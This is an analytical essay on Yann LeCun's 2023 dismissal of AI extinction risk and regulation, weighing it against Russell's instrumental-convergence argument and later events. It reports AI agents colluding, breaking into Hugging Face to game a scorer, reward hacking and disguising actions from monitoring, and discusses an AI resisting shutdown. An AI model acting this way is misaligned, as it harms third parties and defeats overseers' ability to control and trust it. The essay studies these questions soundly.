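# Yann LeCun's October 2023 Financial Times interview on AI extinction risk and regulation

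## The interview and its setting

On 19 October 2023, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. The British government was due to host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park two weeks later. LeCun told the paper that the idea of AI killing humanity was "preposterous", that it was too early to regulate the technology, and that some leading companies wanted safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

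Several of the best-known people in his field publicly disagreed with LeCun. They feared that AI posed an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Two of them had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with LeCun.

### LeCun and Meta in 2023

LeCun became known for his work on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. He joined Bell Labs in 1988 and developed a kind of network there that was suited to images, which he trained to read handwriting. Banks later used a system he helped build to process cheques. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of this time, and TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he endured decades of mockery for working on them.

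Around 2010, LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio set out to revive neural network research under a new name, deep learning. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on speech, practically every speech recogniser on a phone ran on a neural network. The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (*Neural Net Worth*, Communications of the ACM). Journalists began calling them the "godfathers of AI".

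LeCun had joined Facebook in 2013 to run its new AI laboratory, and he remained a professor at New York University. By 2023 the company was competing in large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text, and they generate it one word at a time, using each new word as input for predicting the next.

Google and OpenAI kept their best models to themselves, but Meta's became available to the public. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reported that Meta first offered LLaMA only to selected researchers, but the whole model soon leaked online, and two US senators wrote to ask whether the company had been irresponsible. In July, Meta (2023) announced a successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, and called it "open source". People dispute that label because the licence carries restrictions, as IBM's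 *What is Llama 2?* explains. The more exact term is "open-weight model", meaning one whose trained parameters, the numbers fixed during training, anyone can download and run. LeCun and much of the press call such models "open source".

### From ChatGPT to the summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) described the worries that followed, from misinformation, bias and plagiarism to more speculative fears that AI systems might develop human-like abilities and use them maliciously. Two public appeals in spring 2023 drew attention to the speculative fears.

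The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Bengio is first on the list of prominent supporters, a few places above Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

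The other appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May and was one sentence long. It said that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a priority for the whole world, together with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Hinton, who had resigned from Google so that he could speak openly about the risks. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun did not, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. Meta's executives seem not to have signed either. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, mentions executives from Microsoft and Google, "but notably not Meta".

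DW also noted that the sentence did not explain what the danger was or what anyone should do about it. A person could sign it and still oppose every concrete rule then being proposed. LeCun's absence from the signatories therefore suggests that he disagreed about the danger itself, and his public remarks two weeks later leave little doubt that he did.

Others besides LeCun dissented, for quite different reasons. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington whom Goudarzi quoted, accused the industry of shouting about a monster to distract people from its data theft, its energy use and the biases it was spreading. She thought the technology was already doing harm, whereas LeCun was and still is enthusiastic about AI and thinks its dangers are manageable.

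By October, attention had moved to the meeting at Bletchley Park. LeCun criticized much of the reasoning behind it but confirmed to the Financial Times that he would attend.

### What he told the Financial Times

Other outlets picked up the interview at once, among them PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* and, a day later, Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). It contains three main claims:

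- The idea that AI might kill humanity, by design or by default, is "preposterous", and people believe it because science fiction has taught them that machines smarter than humans would want to take control.
- Regulation is premature, like rules for jet airlines in 1925, because nobody yet has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat.
- Those who call for rules "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", regulatory capture being a situation in which firms shape, to their own advantage, the rules that ought to restrain them.

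The quotation about regulatory capture begins with "They", and the printed words don't make clear who "they" are. Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* took LeCun to mean AI sceptics in general. But in the next paragraph of the Financial Times article, he attributes the demand for rules to the "superiority complex" of some leading technology firms, which argued that only they could develop AI safely. He had made the same complaint about companies in June. The better reading is that "they" are companies, which makes the charge narrower than an accusation against everyone who worries about AI.

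All three claims rested on LeCun's low opinion of the models of the day. He said they "just do not understand how the world works" and could neither plan nor really reason. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, he said, but no self-driving car could train itself to do that. He called OpenAI and Google DeepMind "consistently over-optimistic" and thought the field still needed several "conceptual breakthroughs" to reach human-level intelligence.

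LeCun had his own idea of where the breakthroughs lay. The Decoder's report on the interview, *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, describes a design for an autonomous AI that he had presented in the spring of 2022. The design has six modules, including ones for perception, short-term memory and assessing costs. Its core is a world model, which learns to predict how the world will change after an action so that the system can plan.

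LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would one day be more intelligent than humans in most domains, a prospect he found exciting. He foresaw a second Renaissance in learning, help with climate change and disease, and AI assistants through which everyone would use the digital world, to the point where people would stop using search engines. He said the machines would be "doing our bidding", and that their makers could build "moral character" into them, much as people enact laws to govern human conduct. He and the two other laureates agreed that smarter-than-human machines were possible, but disagreed about how soon such machines would matter and whether people could keep control of them.

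The page for the Financial Times podcast series *Superintelligent AI* lists the article as "AI will never threaten humans, says top AI scientist", which goes further than LeCun's quoted words. The newspaper quotes only one word of his on extinction, "preposterous", and paraphrases the rest, and a technology can threaten people without killing all of them. None of the quotations includes the word "never". The closest he came was a prediction that the smarter machines of the future "will be under our control". That is a strong claim, but it is about systems that he said nobody yet knew how to build.

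Other outlets also varied in how strongly they stated the claim. Business Insider reported that he called it "unlikely" that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity, while The Decoder applied "preposterous" only to today's AI. The Decoder's version is too weak, because the sentence in the Financial Times isn't limited to today's AI, and the lines after it are about machines that have become smarter than humans.

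### Who answered him

The Financial Times article quotes only LeCun. One paragraph reports that Hinton and Bengio had grown alarmed, had called for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced models and had warned of possible existential risks. One sentence reports unnamed critics' fear that powerful models in the wrong hands would worsen disinformation, cyber warfare and bioterrorism. LeCun replied that the internet had flourished only because it stayed open and decentralised. The article includes no direct response from safety advocates, regulators or the companies whose motives and forecasts he criticised. This is common in a short news story built on one interview, but a reader who relied on it alone would have learned LeCun's reasons and only the conclusions of his opponents.

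Gizmodo's writer welcomed a prominent researcher who would dampen the hype, but did accuse LeCun of attacking a straw man, since many critics of AI cared about biased image generators, disinformation and lost jobs. The article also brought up Galactica, an AI research assistant that Meta had taken offline in November 2022 after scientists found that it miscited texts and made up journals. These are fair complaints about what LeCun left out, but they have little bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

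Fuller replies came later in Tech Tonic, the Financial Times technology podcast for which LeCun had given the interview. Its presenters, Madhumita Murgia and John Thornhill, were preparing five episodes on superintelligent AI. The Financial Times released the first, "The Doomers", on 14 November 2023, nearly four weeks after the article and after the summit had ended. It featured LeCun, Bengio and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had been warning about superintelligent machines for more than two decades. The second, "The Utopians", featured LeCun with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, and Bender.

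### Earlier versions of the argument

Little of what LeCun said in October was new. In September 2019, three years before ChatGPT, *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never acquired the survival instinct that leads to the urge to dominate. LeCun already worked for Facebook when he made this argument, but he did not invent it for the regulatory fights of 2023.

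LeCun had already made most of these arguments at a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June 2023. Kahn heard him say that the scenario in which people stumble into building a superintelligence that escapes before they notice "is just preposterous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the phrase as "preposterously ridiculous". That same week, a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit was published, in which 42% thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. As he would in October, LeCun also compared talk of AI safety with asking about the safety of turbojets in 1930, and said that the companies backing a licensing scheme for very large models wanted to quash open-source competitors and poorer startups.

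In Paris, LeCun told reporters that people who call today's large language models unsafe "are right", a remark that did not reappear in the October article and is in tension with its headline. He took comfort in his view that these models were "not the future", and Kahn reported LeCun's prediction that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years.

### LeCun since the interview

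LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. It builds world models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build them and regards large language models as a dead end.

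LeCun's reasoning starts from the difference between words and the physical world. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, which contains too much unpredictable detail. LeCun therefore argues that a world model should learn a simplified description of a situation that leaves out this detail, and make its predictions within that description. Given the present state and an imagined action, the model predicts the next state. To plan, the system searches for a sequence of actions that would lead to its target state.

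AI researchers have not followed him as quickly as he predicted in Paris. In the same conversation, he conceded that many people in AI believe they already have the right approach and only need to scale it up. He also has a new stake in the question, since AMI Labs has much to gain if they are wrong.

LeCun's view of the danger has hardly changed. He still has "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans, though he now says in all domains, whereas in 2023 he said in most. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), an October 2026 interview for *Fortune*, he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini described him as the only one of the three Turing laureates who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.

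## Would a machine smarter than people be dangerous?

LeCun rejects the extinction scenario because he thinks intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, even in humans. If the smartest people wanted to dominate everyone else, he told the Financial Times, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, and he was neither.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made the same point about animals in a 2019 article, writing that intelligence does not produce "the drive for domination, any more than horns do". In the discussion that followed, LeCun brought up orangutans, which are clever but solitary and don't try to dominate one another. On this view, the drive to dominate is an adaptation to life in groups, and machines would have it only if somebody built it into them.

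LeCun also expects people to have time to prepare. In July 2025 he told Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* that human-level AI would arrive gradually (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). Engineers would first build something like a rat or a cat, and could work out how to make it safe long before machines matched people. He still held this view in Seoul on 12 October 2026, where he argued that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that gradual progress rules out the sudden arrival of a superhuman machine (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, in the Korean outlet iNews24).

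LeCun's arguments work well against the plot of a *Terminator* film. Many people do assume that anything cleverer than us would want to rule us, and Einstein is a fair counterexample. LeCun's complaint about science fiction is weaker, since a belief can be true wherever people picked it up. The more serious version of the worry doesn't depend on the machine having ambition or hatred.

### How LeCun would keep control

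LeCun has a particular design in mind and doesn't claim that every powerful machine would be safe. "Moral character" is probably his non-technical name for one part of that design.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described how such a machine would choose between plans. Its world model predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to. A cost module then gives each state a number measuring what LeCun calls "discomfort", and adds up the numbers. The machine revises the sequence repeatedly until the total is low. It carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan.

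LeCun wrote that part of the cost must be fixed, so that neither the machine's own learning nor anyone outside can alter it, because otherwise the machine's behaviour could drift. This part might, for instance, make human company rewarding to the machine and human pain unpleasant. In slides for a July 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) called the approach "objective-driven AI", and in later talks he has described it more simply as an objective plus guardrails. He told Thompson that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", which would make it "safe by construction".

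In an invented example, a delivery robot can cut through a crowded schoolyard (plan A) or go round it (plan B). Plan A is quicker, so its task cost is only 2, but the danger to the children gives it a guardrail cost of 10. Plan B has a task cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. The robot chooses plan B because its total cost is 5, compared with 12 for plan A.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
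|---|---|---|---|
| A, predicted correctly | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A, predicted wrongly | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Now suppose the world model fails to predict that children will run into the robot's path, and gives plan A a guardrail cost of 1. The total for A falls to 3, and the robot drives into the schoolyard. Any predicted guardrail cost below 3 would have had the same effect. The guardrail is still in place and correctly defined, but the robot applied it to an incorrect prediction.

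LeCun acknowledges in his paper that a world model's predictions can be imperfect, for lack of training data or computing power. Such errors matter more when a robot searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome. If the robot considers a thousand routes like A and its world model misjudges just one, making it look best, the robot picks that route even though the model is right about the other 999.

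The 2022 design has two further gaps. The fixed terms can't change, but another module sets how much weight each gets, so a guardrail could stay intact but have very little effect. The machine can also save effort by turning a practised plan into a reflex, which uses neither the world model nor the costs. "Safe by construction" can therefore apply, at most, when the machine is planning. An engineer could probably close both gaps, but the paper doesn't show how.

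The harder problem is what to write in the fixed terms. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tried to fill in LeCun's brief remarks about social drives. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame for whether nearby humans look happy or are praising the robot. Engineers train a network to reproduce the scores, freeze it and install it as a guardrail. A robot that kept people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking it deliriously, might score close to full marks. A capable planner would search for such cases because they score highest. Byrnes grants that a solution probably exists in principle, since most humans care about one another, but he knows of nobody who can write it down.

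LeCun conceded to Thompson that designing guardrails so that the system does nothing intrinsically dangerous is "not a solved problem", though he said it is not "an infeasible problem either". He nevertheless put the chance of an AI system doing something dangerous to at least some people at about the chance that your next jetliner will blow up. The jetliner figure comes from decades of building and flying jetliners, while his is a forecast about machines of his design that don't exist yet. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, reports that the ability of these world models to support planning "remains limited", and demonstrates an improvement on simple control tasks.

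### The robot that fetches the coffee

The main reply to LeCun, instrumental convergence, does not assume that a machine wants to dominate. It is the thesis that capable systems with very different goals have the same reasons to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because doing so makes nearly any goal easier to reach. LeCun debated it publicly in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, in the Facebook comments under LeCun's post about his article. Bengio acted as a kind of moderator. The exchange is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

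Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best strategy includes pressing the button, and he called this "a simple mathematical observation".

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the robot's chance of being switched off is *p*. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero, even though the robot's goal doesn't include survival.

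LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective. Building cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He is right in the toy problem. With a penalty *g* for pressing the button, the robot's expected payoff from pressing it is 1 − *g*, so it will leave the human alone whenever *g* is larger than *p*, the chance of being switched off. If that chance is one in a hundred, a penalty of 0.02 is enough.

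But the fix works only if the designer has thought of the off switch. Zador, arguing on LeCun's side, pointed out that a very powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anybody. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. A penalty for harming people would not have prevented the forcefield. Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have got it right.

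LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. That holds for errands, but much less for open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another commenter had already given. He thought a second machine, built only to stop a rogue one, would win every time if it had similar computing power. Bengio took Russell's worry to be that this second machine would be armed and could have faulty goals of its own. LeCun added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. But a virus has no desire to dominate anyone, so the comparison also suggests that a machine could be dangerous without one.

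Perhaps LeCun's best answer was that people can correct a bad objective when they see its effects. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own case, because a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since societies have always had to fix their rules as they go. By the end he listed points on which the two perhaps agreed, including that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective and that objectives must therefore be updatable. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct.

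That seems hard to reconcile with his design of three years later, in which the fixed terms can't be modified from outside. The machine's makers could presumably shut it down and build a corrected version, but instrumental convergence is a reason to expect a capable machine to resist shutdown.

Bengio thought the dispute was about how much risk to accept. As he read them, LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell was not, because of what the remaining 0.1% might mean. Bengio also worried about badly chosen goals, which do limited, local damage when agents are weak but do more damage and leave less time to react as agents grow more powerful. If he read LeCun correctly, "preposterous" describes LeCun's position poorly, because people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-thousand risks.

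*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a rational agent will protect its present goals from change. It argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. If that is correct, machines may be easier to retrain than Russell's side fears. The objection doesn't affect the coffee robot example, because the robot presses the button while it still has the goal of getting the coffee.

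Bengio has since become far more worried, then somewhat more hopeful. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported his warning that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. Three months later, Fortune (2026) reported that he was "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He proposes "Scientist AI", a system designed to understand the world rather than act in it. Bengio would remove most of a machine's capacity to act, whereas LeCun wants machines that act and would rely on guardrails to keep them safe.

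### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own. OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity exam without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and some of the exam problems may have been impossible to solve.

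Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, summarised the findings of OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents contacted one another without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They could already produce answers by cheating, and broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting the cheating. OpenAI's monitoring missed all this. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

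These agents attacked a company because it was an obstacle to passing a test, and none of them was trying to rule anybody. This fits both LeCun's view that machines don't come with an urge to dominate and Russell's view that they can do harm without one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Russell's argument doesn't predict that sort of solidarity. But the finding is troubling for anyone who hopes to make machines safe by teaching them right from wrong, since these agents knew the attack was wrong and still joined it. In LeCun's terms, a guardrail cost has to outweigh the task, and here it either didn't exist or was too small.

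LeCun told Forlini in October that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, which he said were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

He may well be right about this breach. A sandbox with no route to the internet would have stopped it, and OpenAI has since said that it is strengthening the isolation of the models it tests. But in replying this way, he concedes most of Russell's argument. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve exam problems, not to attack another company. If attacking Hugging Face counts as doing "exactly" what they were asked, then an ordinary assignment can lead a capable system to do serious harm that its makers never intended, which is the point Russell made with his coffee example.

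The answer also undercuts LeCun's 2019 argument, which relied on builders being competent enough that they would never be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He now says that one of the world's leading AI companies did roughly that, and that many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, it is little comfort that the incident was "totally preventable", because the same people will build the next sandbox. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

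LeCun's one remaining good defence is that the breach doesn't test his own design, which would state the objective and the guardrails explicitly. OpenAI's agents run on language models, which in his view have no real objective beyond the prompt, "a very weak specification". He is right that his design wasn't tested, but companies deploying agents today lack the safeguard his optimism depends on. The breach is good evidence for the mechanism. It was serious but came nowhere near threatening humanity, so it is weak evidence about how far the mechanism could go.

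### Can training remove the behaviour?

LeCun expects engineers to find such faults and fix them. In Seoul, as Park reported, he said that developers can fine-tune even language models not to give dangerous answers. OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. The agents' cheating was a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI says it has patched the "vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed, as Forlini reported in August. The company is reporting on its own work, however, and its claim doesn't cover any hacks it failed to notice.

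OpenAI also concedes that some hacks can still slip through, especially as its training tasks become more complex and its models more capable. Training can even make things worse, as unintended communication among the agents "rose sharply over the course of training". The agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those they discussed on their message board. OpenAI could remove impossible problems from an exam, but people who give agents real work often won't know in advance which tasks are impossible.

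It is also hard to check whether a fix has worked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. These disguises were small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But developers who train a model to stop cheating need such transcripts to see whether it has stopped.

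## Was it too early to regulate?

LeCun based his case for waiting on a comparison with regulating jet airlines in 1925, before jets existed. Aviation is a natural example for him because his father, Kahn reported, was an aeronautical engineer.

When LeCun compared AI to turbojets in Paris in June 2023, he was making a point about engineering. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he suggested that Hinton and Bengio lacked the imagination to see the same happening with AI. That point is fair, because it is hard to design safety features for a machine when you don't know how it will work. In October he applied the comparison to law, but a law can require a machine to be safe, and appoint someone to check, without explaining how to build it.

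### Aviation law before the jet

Governments were already regulating aviation in the 1920s. The Paris Convention of 1919 required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness and their pilots to hold licences. In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for registering aircraft, examining pilots and investigating accidents. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the British Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952.

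The airline industry already had inspectors when jets arrived. After two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness, and investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin. Nobody in 1925 could have written a sensible rule about fatigue in jet cabins, and to that extent LeCun is right. But the government could ground the Comet even though nobody had foreseen what would go wrong with it.

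The history is consistent with part of LeCun's argument. The early rules applied to aircraft that people were flying and did not restrict inventors. Frank Whittle, who applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, didn't need an aviation licence to work on it.

### Research and products

LeCun distinguishes between regulating research and regulating products. In the interview, he said regulating "research and development" was "incredibly counterproductive". Ten days later he posted on X that he believed in "product regulations", along with creativity, democracy and market forces, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. In his conversation with Manyika, he recalled his pride in car-safety systems that became mandatory in Europe and that he credits with reducing frontal collisions by 40%.

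Thompson pressed LeCun on the point in July 2025, saying that jetliners are among the most heavily regulated machines in the world and AI had hardly any rules. According to the Digital Watch transcript, LeCun replied that the two were "pretty much the same", because AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also has to pass tests and win government approval. He said chatbots had no such requirements because the risk of their doing major harm was small.

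On this reading, the jet analogy is quite reasonable, because it supports inspecting airliners but not wind tunnels. It works less well for AI, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Unlike a jet engine bolted to a test stand, an experimental agent with a route to the internet can reach other people's computers. A rule that applied only to products on the market would not have covered the internal OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

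LeCun again compared AI to aviation in Seoul in October 2026. Park reported him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The claim depends heavily on that condition, and in aviation governments set and enforce the standards, so the remark is more compatible with regulation than he perhaps intended.

### Could the models plan and reason?

LeCun thought it was too early to regulate partly because he believed the models of 2023 could neither plan nor reason. He also called the debate on existential risk "very premature" until there was a design that could learn as well as a cat. This second claim is stranger than the one about regulation, because bad regulation can do real damage, while discussing a risk too early does very little harm.

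The claim about planning has not held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. To finish a task of that length, an agent usually has to break it into steps, run code, notice what failed and try something else, which is planning in the ordinary sense. The agents' performance is still uneven. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successes still needed a person to step in at least once, according to a September report by Fortune (2026).

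The results in mathematics are even harder to reconcile with the view that AI does not really reason. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI did not succeed mainly by searching for them.

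LeCun had a technical reason for his doubts. He told Thompson that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can't do more computation for a harder question. This is true of a single word, but a model can write out its working before it answers. One that writes 10,000 words before answering "yes" does roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers at once. LeCun said that people mostly think without writing anything down, "unless you do mathematics" or perhaps coding, the two subjects in which he now concedes that language models are smart.

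LeCun made that concession in a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He said that language models mostly store knowledge and regurgitate it, and that they are smart "only" in coding and mathematics, where they can invent new things "a little bit". He said these subjects are exceptions because reasoning in them is closely tied to language and because a computer can automatically check whether a new program or theorem is correct.

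Physics only partly fits this answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. LeCun could reasonably count these as mathematics, since the problems were well defined and each had a definite final answer. His point about automatic checking fits less well, because human physicists wrote the answer key, and errors in it made several of the model's correct answers look wrong at first.

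OpenAI's figures don't match his distinction between coding and other work either. If coding were the special case, agents should do better at writing code than at monitoring a training run, but in these tasks they did much worse at writing code. This is only weak evidence against him, because the tasks may have differed in difficulty.

Even if LeCun is right that the models are clever only in coding and mathematics, that may be enough to justify regulation. Breaking into Hugging Face took skill with software but no understanding of how physical objects behave.

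LeCun can still say he was right about the cat. In Seoul, he pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training, the Chinese financial site JRJ reported. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he also said at the event that language models don't reliably grasp physical laws or predict the results of an action. These serious gaps are a good reason to work on world models. But matching a cat isn't a good threshold for worrying, since AI agents became able to attack a company without reaching it.

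### Learning to drive in 20 hours

LeCun's example of the 17-year-old driver combined two tests, full autonomy and fast learning, and cars have since passed only the first. Waymo's fully driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers.

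But Waymo's cars didn't learn to drive in 20 hours. The project began at Google in 2009. There is no sign that any system has learned to drive as quickly as a teenager does, so this half of LeCun's test remains unmet.

The test is a little unfair, because the teenager starts with 17 years' experience of how things move. LeCun would probably agree, since he makes the same argument for world models. He told Thompson that a four-year-old has taken in as much information through vision as the biggest language models get from all the public text on the internet. A fairer test would train the machine on years of video before giving it 20 hours of driving practice.

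How long a car takes to learn to drive matters more to scientists than to regulators, because a car that learned slowly can hit a pedestrian just as hard as one that learned quickly.

### How much time was there?

LeCun has never said that human-level AI is centuries away. In July 2025 he told Thompson that machines would match or surpass people in nearly all domains "possibly within the next decade". He thought it would probably take longer, and that even getting onto a good path would take at least five years. At the United Nations eleven months later, he ruled out human-level intelligence in the next two or three years and said it would take "much longer".

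The early end of LeCun's own range, a decade from July 2025, is 2035, twelve years after the interview. The first jet flew fourteen years after 1925, so on that estimate the interval in his analogy is about right. The analogy leaves out how much governments could usefully do that far ahead.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for using the time. He spoke to CNBC on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit, after LeCun had accused him and other executives of lobbying for rules that would suit them. In the interview, which NBC Chicago carried, Hassabis described three kinds of risk:

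- Near-term harms, such as misinformation, deepfakes and biased systems.
- Misuse, where bad actors turn a general-purpose technology to harmful ends.
- The longer-term risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that could surpass people at every task, where the difficulty is to keep the systems controllable and make sure they stick to the goals people give them.

Hassabis did not want to wait until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening" to start on this. Of his three kinds of risk, only the last involves technology that, like the jet in 1925, did not exist yet. Deepfakes, biased software and models that criminals could misuse already existed when LeCun gave his interview, so LeCun's analogy is no argument for waiting to deal with them.

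Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed case in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The paper appeared on 24 October, five days after LeCun's interview, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023) announced. Bengio and Hinton wrote it with 22 other academics and experts, by VentureBeat's count, and Russell was among them. They argued that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early. In the revised version that *Science* published in May 2024, as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they proposed that:

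- Governments should adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and that relax if progress slows.
- Developers of the most powerful models should have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risks stay within acceptable limits. Aviation companies already do this.
- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
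- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

The automatic trigger is a clever answer to LeCun's jet analogy because the two sides don't have to agree on a forecast. If he is right about how far off dangerous AI is, the strict rules won't take effect for years. His benchmark of AI that can learn as well as a cat could have been one of the triggers, though a poor one.

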